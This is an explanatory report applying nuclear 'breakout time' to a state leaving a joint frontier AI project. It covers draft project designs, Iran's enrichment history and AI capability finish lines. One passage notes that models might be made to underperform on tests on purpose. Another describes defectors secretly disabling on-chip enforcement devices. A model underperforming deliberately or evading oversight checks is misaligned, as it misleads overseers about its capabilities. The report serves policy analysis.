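# Breakout time for a state that leaves a joint AI project

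## What a joint frontier AI project is, and what a departing member takes

Breakout time is a term from nuclear arms control for the time a state would need to make enough nuclear material for a bomb after deciding to build one. Negotiators care about it because it is how long they would have to react.

The same measure can apply to artificial intelligence. Several researchers have proposed a joint project, funded and overseen by several governments, to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems in existence at a given date. A member that left might keep the data centers on its soil, its trained staff and much of what they had learned, and start its own program. The remaining members would want to know how soon that program could reach a worrying level of capability. That interval is the AI version of breakout time, and estimating it requires specifying both the event that starts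 it and the capability that ends it.

Writers on such projects say that a member state "defects" when it leaves to run its own program, openly or in secret. The word implies no moral judgement. No such project exists, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from formal models, draft agreements, nuclear history and the records of companies that built AI programs from scratch.

### Making a frontier model

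A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a page of text, into an output, such as the next word. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A model may have a trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up two terabytes and fit on a single commercial disk, though producing them can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training.

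*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI governance initiative and partner institutions, lists the core inputs as compute, talent and data. Compute means the AI chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity they use. Most of the data is public text from the internet. The costly part is material that experts write or label, which private companies usually own.

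Staff first train many small models to learn which network designs, data mixtures and settings are worth scaling up, and many of these experiments fail. In the main training run, the network processes trillions of words, predicting each next one, and after every batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The run takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of linked chips, or more. Staff then train the model further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems, where the algorithm reinforces successful attempts. This last stage turns a text predictor into a model that can hold a conversation or carry out a job.

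Engineers measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that the main run takes six operations per weight per word-piece of text. Several proposals use a threshold of 10^27 FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of account, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real training, so a run of that size needs about 29 million chip-days.

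Abecassis and colleagues give chip counts for October 2025, in H100 equivalents: 1,079,000 in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. If each group's chips formed one cluster, which they do not, the run would take about four weeks in the US, four months in China and a year in the other G7 countries. Research experiments would take additional time, and the counts are more than a year old. Still, the differences in chip counts explain why middle-sized states talk about pooling resources.

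Rising costs have the same effect. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $480 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading compute cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They extrapolate from past growth rates and warn that the underlying figures may be unreliable.

### Three designs for a joint project

The most concrete proposal is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organization Forethought that includes a plain-English draft treaty. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposed project is modeled on Intelsat, which a group of governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

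"Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members. The US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to chipmaking. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder, because Forethought wants to keep open the chance that China joins later. Other states and very large companies could buy in. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop the AI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

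Votes are allocated by equity. The US holds 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, and countries in good standing receive 10%. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages, though companies that buy it get no vote. The US can therefore decide any ordinary question alone. Major questions, such as what values to train into the model or when to release its weights, need two thirds of the votes. The note's summary also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which would let any four founders block the US. The draft treaty text omits this requirement, so under that text the US needs only the support of other voters holding fewer than 15 percentage points.

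While the US kept its votes, the other members could not lawfully punish it for anything, because enforcing the agreement is itself a major question and the other members together hold at most 48% of the equity.

Forethought proposes several measures to guard against the US taking full control of the data centers once AGI exists. Half the project's compute would be in the US and half on the territory of other founders. The leaders of every founding state would have access to off switches for the data centers. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, with two thirds of the founders needed to unlock them, if engineers can make such a scheme work. The note offers much less on the departure of a smaller founder, and the draft treaty contains no withdrawal clause.

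Abecassis and colleagues start from the opposite worry and propose a project that would exclude both the US and China. Its members would be what they call bridge powers, states with real AI talent and infrastructure but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise holds that no middle power can match the US or China individually. Abecassis and colleagues' blueprint is looser than Forethought's note. It specifies no membership list or voting shares, only that member states would oversee the project and appointed managers would be free to run it. It is more definite about siting. The project would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, because talent and chips both work better when concentrated. Some members would host a large part of the project and others none of it. Members would share costs, receive research findings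 regularly and perhaps license the finished models.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a third design, a partnership of the US government, its allies and leading Western companies, modeled on the program that built the F-35 fighter jet. In that program, allies pay in at different tiers, which affect how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. The AI clusters would be in the US, protected by its security agencies. Washington would make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who could always withdraw. Belfield ranks this design as more legitimate and safer than a private or purely national project, but less feasible than either.

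### What governments have actually started

No multinational project was training a frontier model in early December 2026. The closest to one was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes the laboratory as a non-profit with €800 million in private pledges over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory is to work on frontier models, but its initial funding would not have bought the leading cluster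 of 2025. Much will depend on how much public computing time it receives.

Other European schemes share money or machines. *Turning strategy into action* (2026) describes a competition that the European Commission opened in February to fund a single project that would train a large European model. This is closer to a research grant than to a program that governments run. *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports that in July the EU invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large computing sites that companies and universities could use. They would receive up to €10 billion of public money and an expected €20 billion or more of private investment.

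Wider groupings of states focus on supervising frontier AI developers rather than building AI together. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that 21 countries and the Commission want mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body.

### What a leaver takes and what it loses

A departing state could keep the project data centers on its territory (hosted compute), whoever owns them. It could also bring home its people, with the skills they gained in the project. It would know at least some of the project's methods, including which designs worked, which data helped, and which expensive ideas failed. It might also hold model weights. How much it keeps of each depends heavily on the project's design, as the table shows. The table's entries on people are inferences from how each project would recruit.

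| | "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | Project without the US and China (Abecassis and colleagues) | US-led partnership (Belfield) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted compute | Half the total for the US; some share of the other half for another founder | A core facility, or nothing | Everything for the US; nothing for an ally |
| People | Citizens working for the hired companies | Researchers recruited to the core facilities | Staff on loan and subcontractors' employees |
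| Methods | Whatever its staff know; the project owns the rights | Findings that members receive regularly | Whatever the US chose to share |
| Weights | One encrypted part | Possibly a full copy, if members license the model that way | A full copy only if a licensed body in the country runs the model |

Under "Intelsat for AGI", the eight founders other than the US would together host half of the project's compute. If they split that half evenly, each would host about 6% of the total, and a founder that left would give up the other 94%. But Forethought's draft would also allow one country, say one with cheap power and quick building permits, to host the entire non-American half. That country would keep far more compute if it left, and a treaty could produce either arrangement without anybody having considered breakout time.

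A state that leaves loses its chip supply as well as the other members' compute. Its installed chips keep working unless someone has disabled them, but they age, and no state makes advanced chips alone. Members of Forethought's project have the right to buy frontier chips. A country that trains a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission loses its good standing, and with it all AI-related trade. Belfield would back his partnership with a separate agreement that withholds the best chips from states outside the rules. Some leavers could retaliate. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Forethought lists the threat to withhold them as a source of leverage for smaller founders. That leverage is more useful for bargaining than for building AI, because a lithography machine can't help train a model until somebody else's factory has made chips with it.

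The leaver also stops learning from its former partners, so it knows the project's methods only as they stood when it left, while the others continue to make discoveries. This loss would grow if AI systems speed up research, as Abecassis and colleagues expect. The leaver must also fund its program alone. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that any single bridge power could sustain a frontier program with its own compute unless it moved to something like a wartime economy. If they are right, a middle-sized defector might well reach the level the project had when it left but be unable to keep pace afterwards.

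### Why a member might leave

The most obvious reason to leave is to reach AGI first. A member that believes AGI is close, and that whoever gets there first will dominate, may prefer to finish the work alone. This is the case Forethought fears, and it applies mainly to the US, which would have half the machines and presumably most of the staff. A smaller member could also leave because it fears the US will take over and wants some capability of its own before that happens.

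Even without a race, fear of dependence would be reason enough for a state to join a joint project. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a state relying on foreign AI is exposed to data theft, worse terms and a sudden cut-off. European leaders already make this argument. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told the Paris conference that both the US and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The same fear can lead a state to leave a joint project once it depends on another member.

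A member may also leave for more ordinary reasons. If it has few votes, it may lose an argument about safety, military use or what values the model should have. The project may be slow and expensive. Belfield concedes that the F-35 program became notorious for overruns, and Forethought names bureaucracy as a reason a joint project could fall behind its competitors. A new government may dislike the deal, or the member may get a better offer. Belfield sketches a rival project without the US that would combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls it very much a second-best option for the allies, partly because several of them rely on American military protection.

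A state that leaves over money may never train a large model, while one that leaves for the prize will have prepared for months and will take whatever it can. The remaining members may not be able to tell which they are facing, so they need to know how long a departing state, whatever its motive, would need to reach a stated level of AI capability, counting from a stated event, with what it took and without what it lost.

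## Breakout time in nuclear arms control

The core of a nuclear weapon needs plutonium, or uranium that is about 90% U-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Producing that material is usually the hardest and most expensive part of building a bomb, and it happens in plants that inspectors can visit. Arms control experts therefore judge how close a state is to a weapon mainly by how soon it could have the material.

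In Iran's case, the material that counts toward breakout is weapons-grade uranium, as Olli Heinonen explains in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Heinonen used to run inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks nuclear programs. Simon Henderson, writing for the Washington Institute some years later, notes that "breakout" can also have a legal sense, abandoning the commitments of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which North Korea left in 2003. A state can break out in one sense without doing so in the other.

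### The quantities in the calculation

The IAEA safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% U-235), it is 25 kg of U-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

Natural uranium is only 0.7% U-235. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which is slightly heavier, and a gas centrifuge uses the difference in weight to separate them. Operators combine the uranium with fluorine to make a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a fast-spinning cylinder, where the heavier molecules drift toward the wall. One centrifuge raises the concentration of U-235 only a little, so engineers link many in a "cascade", where each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. The leftover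 gas, called tails, still contains some U-235.

The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort this sorting takes. Physicists give a mixture with a fraction x of U-235 the value V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), which is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The separative work is the value gained:

W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

Here P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed, and the x terms are their concentrations. Making one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium, with tails at 0.4%, takes about 288 kg of feed and 170 SWU. A significant quantity therefore takes about 4,700 SWU. A plant that extracts more of the U-235 from its feed needs less uranium but more separative work. Heinonen uses a round figure of 5,000 SWU for a significant quantity.

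### Iran in 2015

In early 2015 Iran was running about 9,000 of its first-generation centrifuges, the IR-1, and had nearly as many again installed but idle. At its best an IR-1 did about 1 SWU of work a year. Heinonen divides the work needed by the yearly output:

5,000 SWU ÷ (9,000 machines × 1 SWU a year) ≈ 0.56 years

That is between six and seven months. Switching on the idle machines would have cut it to about three.

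This calculation assumes that Iran would start from natural uranium, but Iran also had several tons of uranium hexafluoride enriched to about 3.5%, roughly the grade used in power reactors. Most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning, when a plant has to remove a huge amount of U-238 to raise the share of U-235 by a few percentage points. The table shows how much difference it makes to start with enriched uranium. The figures for SWU per kilogram come from examples that Henderson worked out with a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, and the other figures follow by multiplication.

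| Starting material | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | SWU for one significant quantity | Time at 9,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 170 | 4,700 | 6.3 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 63 | 1,800 | 2.3 months |
| Enriched to 19.75% | 18 | 490 | About three weeks |

Heinonen estimated three months from the 3.5% stock, and American officials at the time spoke of about two months. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons, estimated 1.6 months. It assumed a smaller bomb, with a finished core of 16 kg, and left more U-235 in the tails, which uses more feed but takes less enrichment work.

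The Wisconsin Project estimated 6.8 months starting from natural uranium, close to Heinonen's estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because two differences in their assumptions almost cancel. The Wisconsin Project assumed that a bomb requires 4,000 SWU instead of 5,000, and that each machine produces 0.79 SWU a year instead of 1.

### How the 2015 deal bought a year

In July 2015 Iran and six world powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, a guide from an American advocacy group, sets out the deal's main limits. For ten years Iran could install 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them. For 15 years it could hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas. If each centrifuge does 1 separative work unit (SWU) a year, 5,060 of them need just under a year to do 5,000 SWU.

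The deal needed limits on both centrifuges and enriched uranium. The Wisconsin Project calculates that if Iran had cut its centrifuges to 5,060 but kept its old stockpile, it could have made enough material for a bomb in 2.9 months. The 300 kg of enriched uranium that the deal permitted would yield only about a quarter of a significant quantity, so Iran would have had to make most of the material from natural uranium.

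Still, the one-year estimate depended on assumptions. Before the deal, Heinonen estimated a breakout time of seven to eight months for 6,500 machines and a 500 kg stock. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated a full year for 6,000 machines and the same stock, according to an early 2015 essay from FPRI, an American foreign-policy think tank. An 8% difference in the number of machines can't explain a gap that large. Presumably the analysts disagreed about how well the machines would run and how long Iran would need to rearrange them. Heinonen said it was important to know which parameters Washington had used.

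### What the figure excludes

Breakout time ends when a state has enough enriched uranium gas for one bomb. Iran would then have to turn the gas into metal, cast and machine a core, surround it with explosives and detonators, and fit the result to a missile. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson, Arms Control Association, 2020) reports that former US officials estimated this work would take about a year. According to a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020, Iran would need six months to make the material and about two years to build the bomb.

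The total time can be shorter than the sum of these times, because a state can make the other components while its centrifuges are running, or long before. Lincy and Milhollin (2025) point out in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* that such work fits in a laboratory and is hard to detect.

The arithmetic also assumes that every machine runs continuously at its expected output. Breakout takes longer in practice because centrifuges break, saboteurs interfere, and a new cascade has to run for a while before operators can draw any product from it. A state could shorten the time by building a smaller bomb. The Wisconsin Project cites an estimate that a moderately skilled team could build one with 7 kg of weapons-grade uranium if it accepted an explosion slightly weaker than Hiroshima's.

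Breakout estimates also leave out secret plants, which is a more serious omission. Analysts call this route "sneak-out", and US intelligence agencies judged it likelier than an open dash at declared sites. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, a more powerful model derived from a Pakistani design, would fit into a space about twice the size of a hockey rink. Starting from natural uranium, the centrifuges could produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb in four months. Breakout time measures how long a dash to a weapon would take using inspected facilities. Lincy and Milhollin add that no country has ever diverted such facilities for this purpose, probably because the risk of discovery and attack is so high.

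Heinonen describes a slower method, "creep-out", in which a state gradually exceeds its limits. Under the 2013 interim agreement, Iran should have kept its stock of 3.5% enriched uranium gas below 7.5 tons, but no later IAEA report showed the stock below that limit.

One bomb would also probably not be worth the risk, since a state would have to either use it up in a test or keep it without being sure that it works. Iran would probably want material for at least two or three, which would take longer to produce and give others more chance to notice.

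A short breakout time doesn't show that a state plans to build a bomb. Specialists use the term "nuclear latency" for the position of a state that could build a weapon but hasn't decided to. In 2007 the US intelligence community concluded that Iran was in this position, and in 2016 the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, said that Iran faced no insurmountable technical barrier. Limits on centrifuges lengthen the time a latent state would need, but its engineers keep their knowledge.

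### Conversion time and timely warning

The IAEA's formal objective is the "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material. To decide what counts as timely, it estimates conversion times, meaning how long a state would need to turn each form of material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimates are for the worst case, in which the state already has the necessary workshops, has practiced with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts.

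The physicist Thomas Cochran compared these estimates with the agency's targets for detecting a diversion. His *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) gives the targets that apply where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection target |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
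| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either one inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran finds the shortest conversion time realistic because, by his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He objects to the targets because a state that diverted metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts before the next one. Even if inspectors raised the alarm at once, he argues, the agency could hardly write its report and bring the matter to the UN Security Council in time.

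American law sets a standard of "timely warning" for detecting the diversion of nuclear fuel. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, officials deciding whether another country may reprocess American-supplied fuel must consider whether the US would learn of a diversion well before that country could make a bomb. Even an accurate warning doesn't meet the standard if it comes too late for anyone to act on.

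Heinonen applies the same reasoning to Iran, arguing that the breakout time a deal secures has to cover both detection and action. If Iran did not try to hide a violation, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to respond. If it did, the agency would rely on dust samples from the plants. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and explanations would take another month. He thinks this would leave three or four months to act, which fits a breakout time of about seven months. A breakout time of a full year would leave eight or nine.

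### The dispute over the headline number

John Kerry, then US secretary of state, promised that the deal would extend Iran's breakout time from about two months to at least a year. The FPRI essay called the pledge nearly meaningless. It pointed out that one bomb's worth of material is not a useful goal for Iran, and argued that the limits were too easy to reverse. Iran would disconnect and store its surplus centrifuges, but analysts could not find a way to disable them that would take more than six months to undo. The limit on stock was even weaker, because it worked only while Iran kept giving up or converting new material. By claiming an accident at the conversion plant, Iran could let the stock grow for months. Outsiders also didn't know how many centrifuges Iran had beyond those it had declared.

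FPRI doubted that extra time would help much, because the US or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb the plants, and diplomats were unlikely to dissuade a government that had already started racing to build a bomb. The threat of a prompt strike might deter Iran better than the prospect of a year of negotiations. The essay quoted Gary Samore, a former White House arms control official, who said the administration needed a one-year figure to win support for the deal from Congress and allies.

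Davenport and Masterson support the JCPOA, but they think that talk of breakout makes an Iranian bomb seem inevitable and encourages the idea that somebody must attack before Iran builds one. They still count a longer breakout time as a critical benefit of the deal, because it gives other governments time to intervene. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, says that if breakout time is very short, force is the only response left.

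The critics are right that breakout time is a poor forecast of when a state will have a bomb. It works better as a measure of warning time, and it lets negotiators compare packages of limits, provided they use the same assumptions for each. Counting centrifuges can't show whether Iran's leaders would back down halfway through a dash for a bomb, because that depends on politics.

### From the US withdrawal to late 2026

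The US left the JCPOA in May 2018. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year, and in January 2019 American intelligence still put its breakout time at about 12 months. Iran then began to exceed the limits, openly and in steps. It passed the stockpile limit in the summer of 2019, and by June 2020 it held more than a ton of low-enriched uranium, which brought estimates of its breakout time down to between three and six months. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% in April.

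By May 2025 Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Lincy and Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project calculated that enriching enough of it to 90% for one bomb would take 96 separative work units (SWU). Iran's main plants could do about 130 SWU a day. In theory they could therefore enrich enough for one bomb in less than a day, and Lincy and Milhollin estimated that enriching enough for five would take about a week.

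By the group's figures, Iran would have needed about 955 SWU in late 2015 to enrich enough of its 3.5% uranium stock for one bomb. By 2025 the work remaining had fallen about tenfold, while Iran's enrichment capacity had grown between six and seven times. The richer stock therefore shortened the breakout time somewhat more than the extra capacity did.

Once breakout time had fallen to days, the time needed to build the weapon became the more useful figure. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, US intelligence estimated that Iran would need one to two weeks to produce the material for a bomb and at least three months to build a weapon it could deliver. Israel's Mossad gave a shorter estimate of 15 days, largely because it was estimating the time to build a crude device.

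In June 2025 Israel and the US bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that US agencies then raised their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb from 3–6 months to 9–12 months. These estimates cover the finished weapon, so they can't be compared with the JCPOA's 12 months, which covers only the material.

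A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. Two months later the estimate had not changed, partly because the attacks had focused on conventional military targets. A truce in April did not last. By July US strikes had resumed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

The IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% since June 2025, though its guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, as Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported in November. The agency puts the stock at 440.9 kg, enough for as many as ten bombs after further enrichment. Iran refuses to discuss inspections while it is under threat of attack.

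Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the US, Britain, France and Germany complained at an IAEA board meeting on 19 November 2026 that the agency had lacked "continuity of knowledge" of the stock for a year and a half. Continuity of knowledge means an unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera recordings that lets inspectors account for material between visits. The record was already incomplete before the war. In February 2021 Iran stopped sharing data from the plants that make centrifuges, and in June 2022 it had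 the agency's monitoring equipment removed from them, so three years before the first strikes outsiders were unsure how many centrifuges existed.

Without inspectors, nobody outside Iran can repeat the 2015 breakout calculation with any confidence. If the stock of 60% enriched uranium is intact and Iran has one hidden cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges, one of its most powerful models, it could make enough material for a bomb in about a month, at the output Lincy and Milhollin assume. The cascade would fit in a space smaller than a tennis court. If the stock is out of reach under rubble, Iran would need four months even with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges in a secret plant, plus the time to build the plant if it doesn't already exist. The IAEA cannot currently rule out either case.

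Without inspectors, estimates of breakout time span a wider range, and a dash for a weapon would take longer to detect because detection now depends largely on foreign intelligence services. Other governments could therefore expect less warning.

### Why analysts could calculate it

A fixed quantity, a known rate and a countable stock made the 2015 estimate possible. The quantity is 25 kg of U-235. Experts dispute this figure, and Cochran and his colleagues wanted to cut it to about an eighth, but it gives everybody the same threshold. The threshold also stays the same from year to year because the physics of a given bomb design does not change.

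The enrichment rate came from more than a decade of published IAEA data on the IR-1 centrifuge, and the US reportedly ran a cascade of IR-1s to check its assumptions. Newer centrifuges had no such public record, which is one reason the 2020 estimates of breakout time ranged from three to six months.

Inspectors could count Iran's stock because uranium is a physical substance that they can weigh and seal, and because shipping it abroad reduces the amount Iran has. Anyone estimating how soon a defector could reach a given level of AI capability needs a substitute for each of these properties, or has to accept a much wider range of estimates.

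## When the clock starts and stops for an AI program

Inspectors can measure a state's uranium against a significant quantity, the 25 kg of U-235 that might make a bomb. AI has no equivalent, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it could cause a catastrophe. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog, knowing that the edge is getting closer but not where it is. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop work on superintelligence well before AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe.

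A training threshold such as 10^27 FLOP is a poor substitute for the 25 kg threshold because it measures the effort that goes into a model, which is a weak guide to the result. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to keep improving under a fixed cap on training compute because developers will keep finding better data and algorithms. The same 10^27 operations therefore yield a more capable model each year, whereas the 25 kg stays fixed. The danger from AI also depends partly on how advanced other states' programs are. A bomb can destroy a city however many bombs other states have, but much of what governments fear from a rival's AI program is that it will get ahead of their own.

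Anyone estimating an AI breakout time has to choose when the interval starts and ends, and these choices vary even within a single document. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), defines breakout time in one place as the time an actor would need to carry out some prohibited AI activity. Elsewhere it is the time needed to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of capability, or the time it takes to succeed "once efforts start in earnest". The agenda also includes the question of how long China or North Korea would need to make a chip as good as the H100. These are different intervals, so an estimate of one can't be used as an estimate of another.

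### Starting events

The nuclear definition starts the clock when a state decides to build a bomb. For a state leaving a joint AI project, this definition would give the longest interval because it includes all the quiet preparation, such as recruiting staff, finding money and buying chips. A government planning its own exit would want that figure, but the other members could not use it because they would probably learn the date of the decision years later, if ever.

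The first forbidden act is easier to identify. It might be copying model weights to an undeclared site or diverting chips from a declared one. But the treaty's wording determines which acts are forbidden. A member could build spare power stations at home and send hundreds of engineers to learn the project's methods without starting the clock, if the drafters had not thought to prohibit these acts.

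The other members can't react until they detect a breach, which may happen late. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares two kinds of agreement that rely on devices built into AI chips. If the devices only verify how each side uses its chips, a state that catches another cheating can abandon the agreement at once and compete on equal terms. If the devices enforce the limits themselves, a defector could secretly spend months working out how to disable the devices. Its rivals would start on the same problem only after discovering the breach, so the defector would keep its head start.

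Formal notice and open seizure of the data centers are the easiest events to date because they are public, but they can be misleading starting points. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement to limit AI. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for twelve and requires the departing state to give up its large chip clusters in the meantime. If the clock started with notice under MIRI's draft, it would run for a year while the state's capacity shrank. A state that seized the machines would give no notice. Governments can also dispute whether an exit is valid. Finke points out that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Nonproliferation Treaty as legitimate.

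The choice of starting point can change the breakout time severalfold. Suppose a government decides in January to leave and starts copying weights in May. The other members notice the copying in October, and the government seizes its data centers in December. If the new program reaches its goal the following June, the breakout time is 17 months counted from the decision, 13 from the first forbidden act (the copying), 8 from detection and 6 from the seizure.

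### Finish lines

The choice of when to stop the clock matters even more. A member that left with a working copy of the project's current model and 5,000 H100 chips could run the model easily, since a two-terabyte model fits in the memory of about 25 such chips, but it would have far too few chips to train a new model from scratch. A training run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 29 million chip-days, which is 16 years on all 5,000 chips.

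If breakout means matching the frontier as it stood at exit, a state that leaves with a copy of the weights has broken out as soon as its engineers get the copy running. For a state that leaves without the weights, breakout time is easier to estimate under this definition than under any other, because the model to be matched already exists, and the project's members know that it can be built and roughly what it cost. But a state that takes three years to match that model may still be far behind the current frontier.

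Breakout could instead mean staying within a stated lag of a moving frontier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a mathematical study of AI pauses, defines calendar lag as the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The copied model starts with a lag of zero and falls a month further behind every month. If the limit is six months, the leaver stays within it for six months and then drops out unless it has a better model. It could train the copied model further, which takes much less compute than starting again, but the remaining project would be doing the same with many more chips, so the leaver might never get back within the limit.

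Catching up with a leader that has stopped can take longer than the current gap between the two programs. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, puts China's AI about four to eight months behind America's. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from using American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies stopped, China would have no new material from them to copy. A defector could face the same slowdown if its former partners cut it off, even while it was still catching up with work they had finished.

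A third possibility is to stop the clock when the state has a specified dangerous capability. For the state with 5,000 chips, breakout time then depends on which capability is specified. If the copied model can already help someone make a biological weapon, the state has that capability on the first day. If the capability is automating AI research, the copied model may have most of the skill, but the state has few chips for running the experiments that the research requires.

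This kind of finish line suits people who worry about misuse or loss of control, since a program can be dangerous even if it is far behind the leader. It is hard to apply because each capability needs a definition and a test. The AI Futures Project uses two milestones. The first, "Automated Coder", is reached when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. The second, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is reached when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. To track progress between them, the group suggests a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It warns that companies might make their models underperform on purpose. It thinks auditors with access to a company could probably catch this, but a defector would have little reason to let them in.

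The most demanding finish line is a decisive lead, one large enough to settle the contest. The state with 5,000 chips has no chance of reaching it. A defector that starts level with the others moves ahead as soon as it makes any progress they don't, but that lead may not be decisive. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind cheats from the start of a three-year pause and passes the frozen leader after a year. The leader still reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI first if it waits out the pause and then restarts.

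Nobody has established how large a decisive lead would be. Gan measures it in months of full-speed progress and tries several values for two equal rivals that have agreed to pause. With the model's default inputs, the agreement can last about 12 months if a year's lead is decisive, and almost 23 months if the lead must be 18 months. If six months is enough, the agreement can't start. The time needed to gain a given lead shrinks during a pause because both sides keep adding chips. After two years, research capacity in the model has quadrupled, and a secret program could make in 3.9 months the progress that would have taken a year at the start.

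### A pause set by breakout time

In September 2026, ahead of an expected summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, a proposal appeared online for an AI pause modeled on the Iran deal. Negotiators would choose a dangerous level of capability, then set the permitted level far enough below it that even a skilled, well-funded team would need a given number of years to cross the gap. In the terms used above, the clock runs from the first forbidden act to a named dangerous capability. Most other plans for a pause would freeze AI at its current level, prohibit some dangerous capability, or cap the number of chips that anyone may use.

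The author names two such capabilities. One is fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI without human help. The other is the ability to carry out a biological attack on people, for example by helping to create a new virus. The minimum breakout time should be two to three years.

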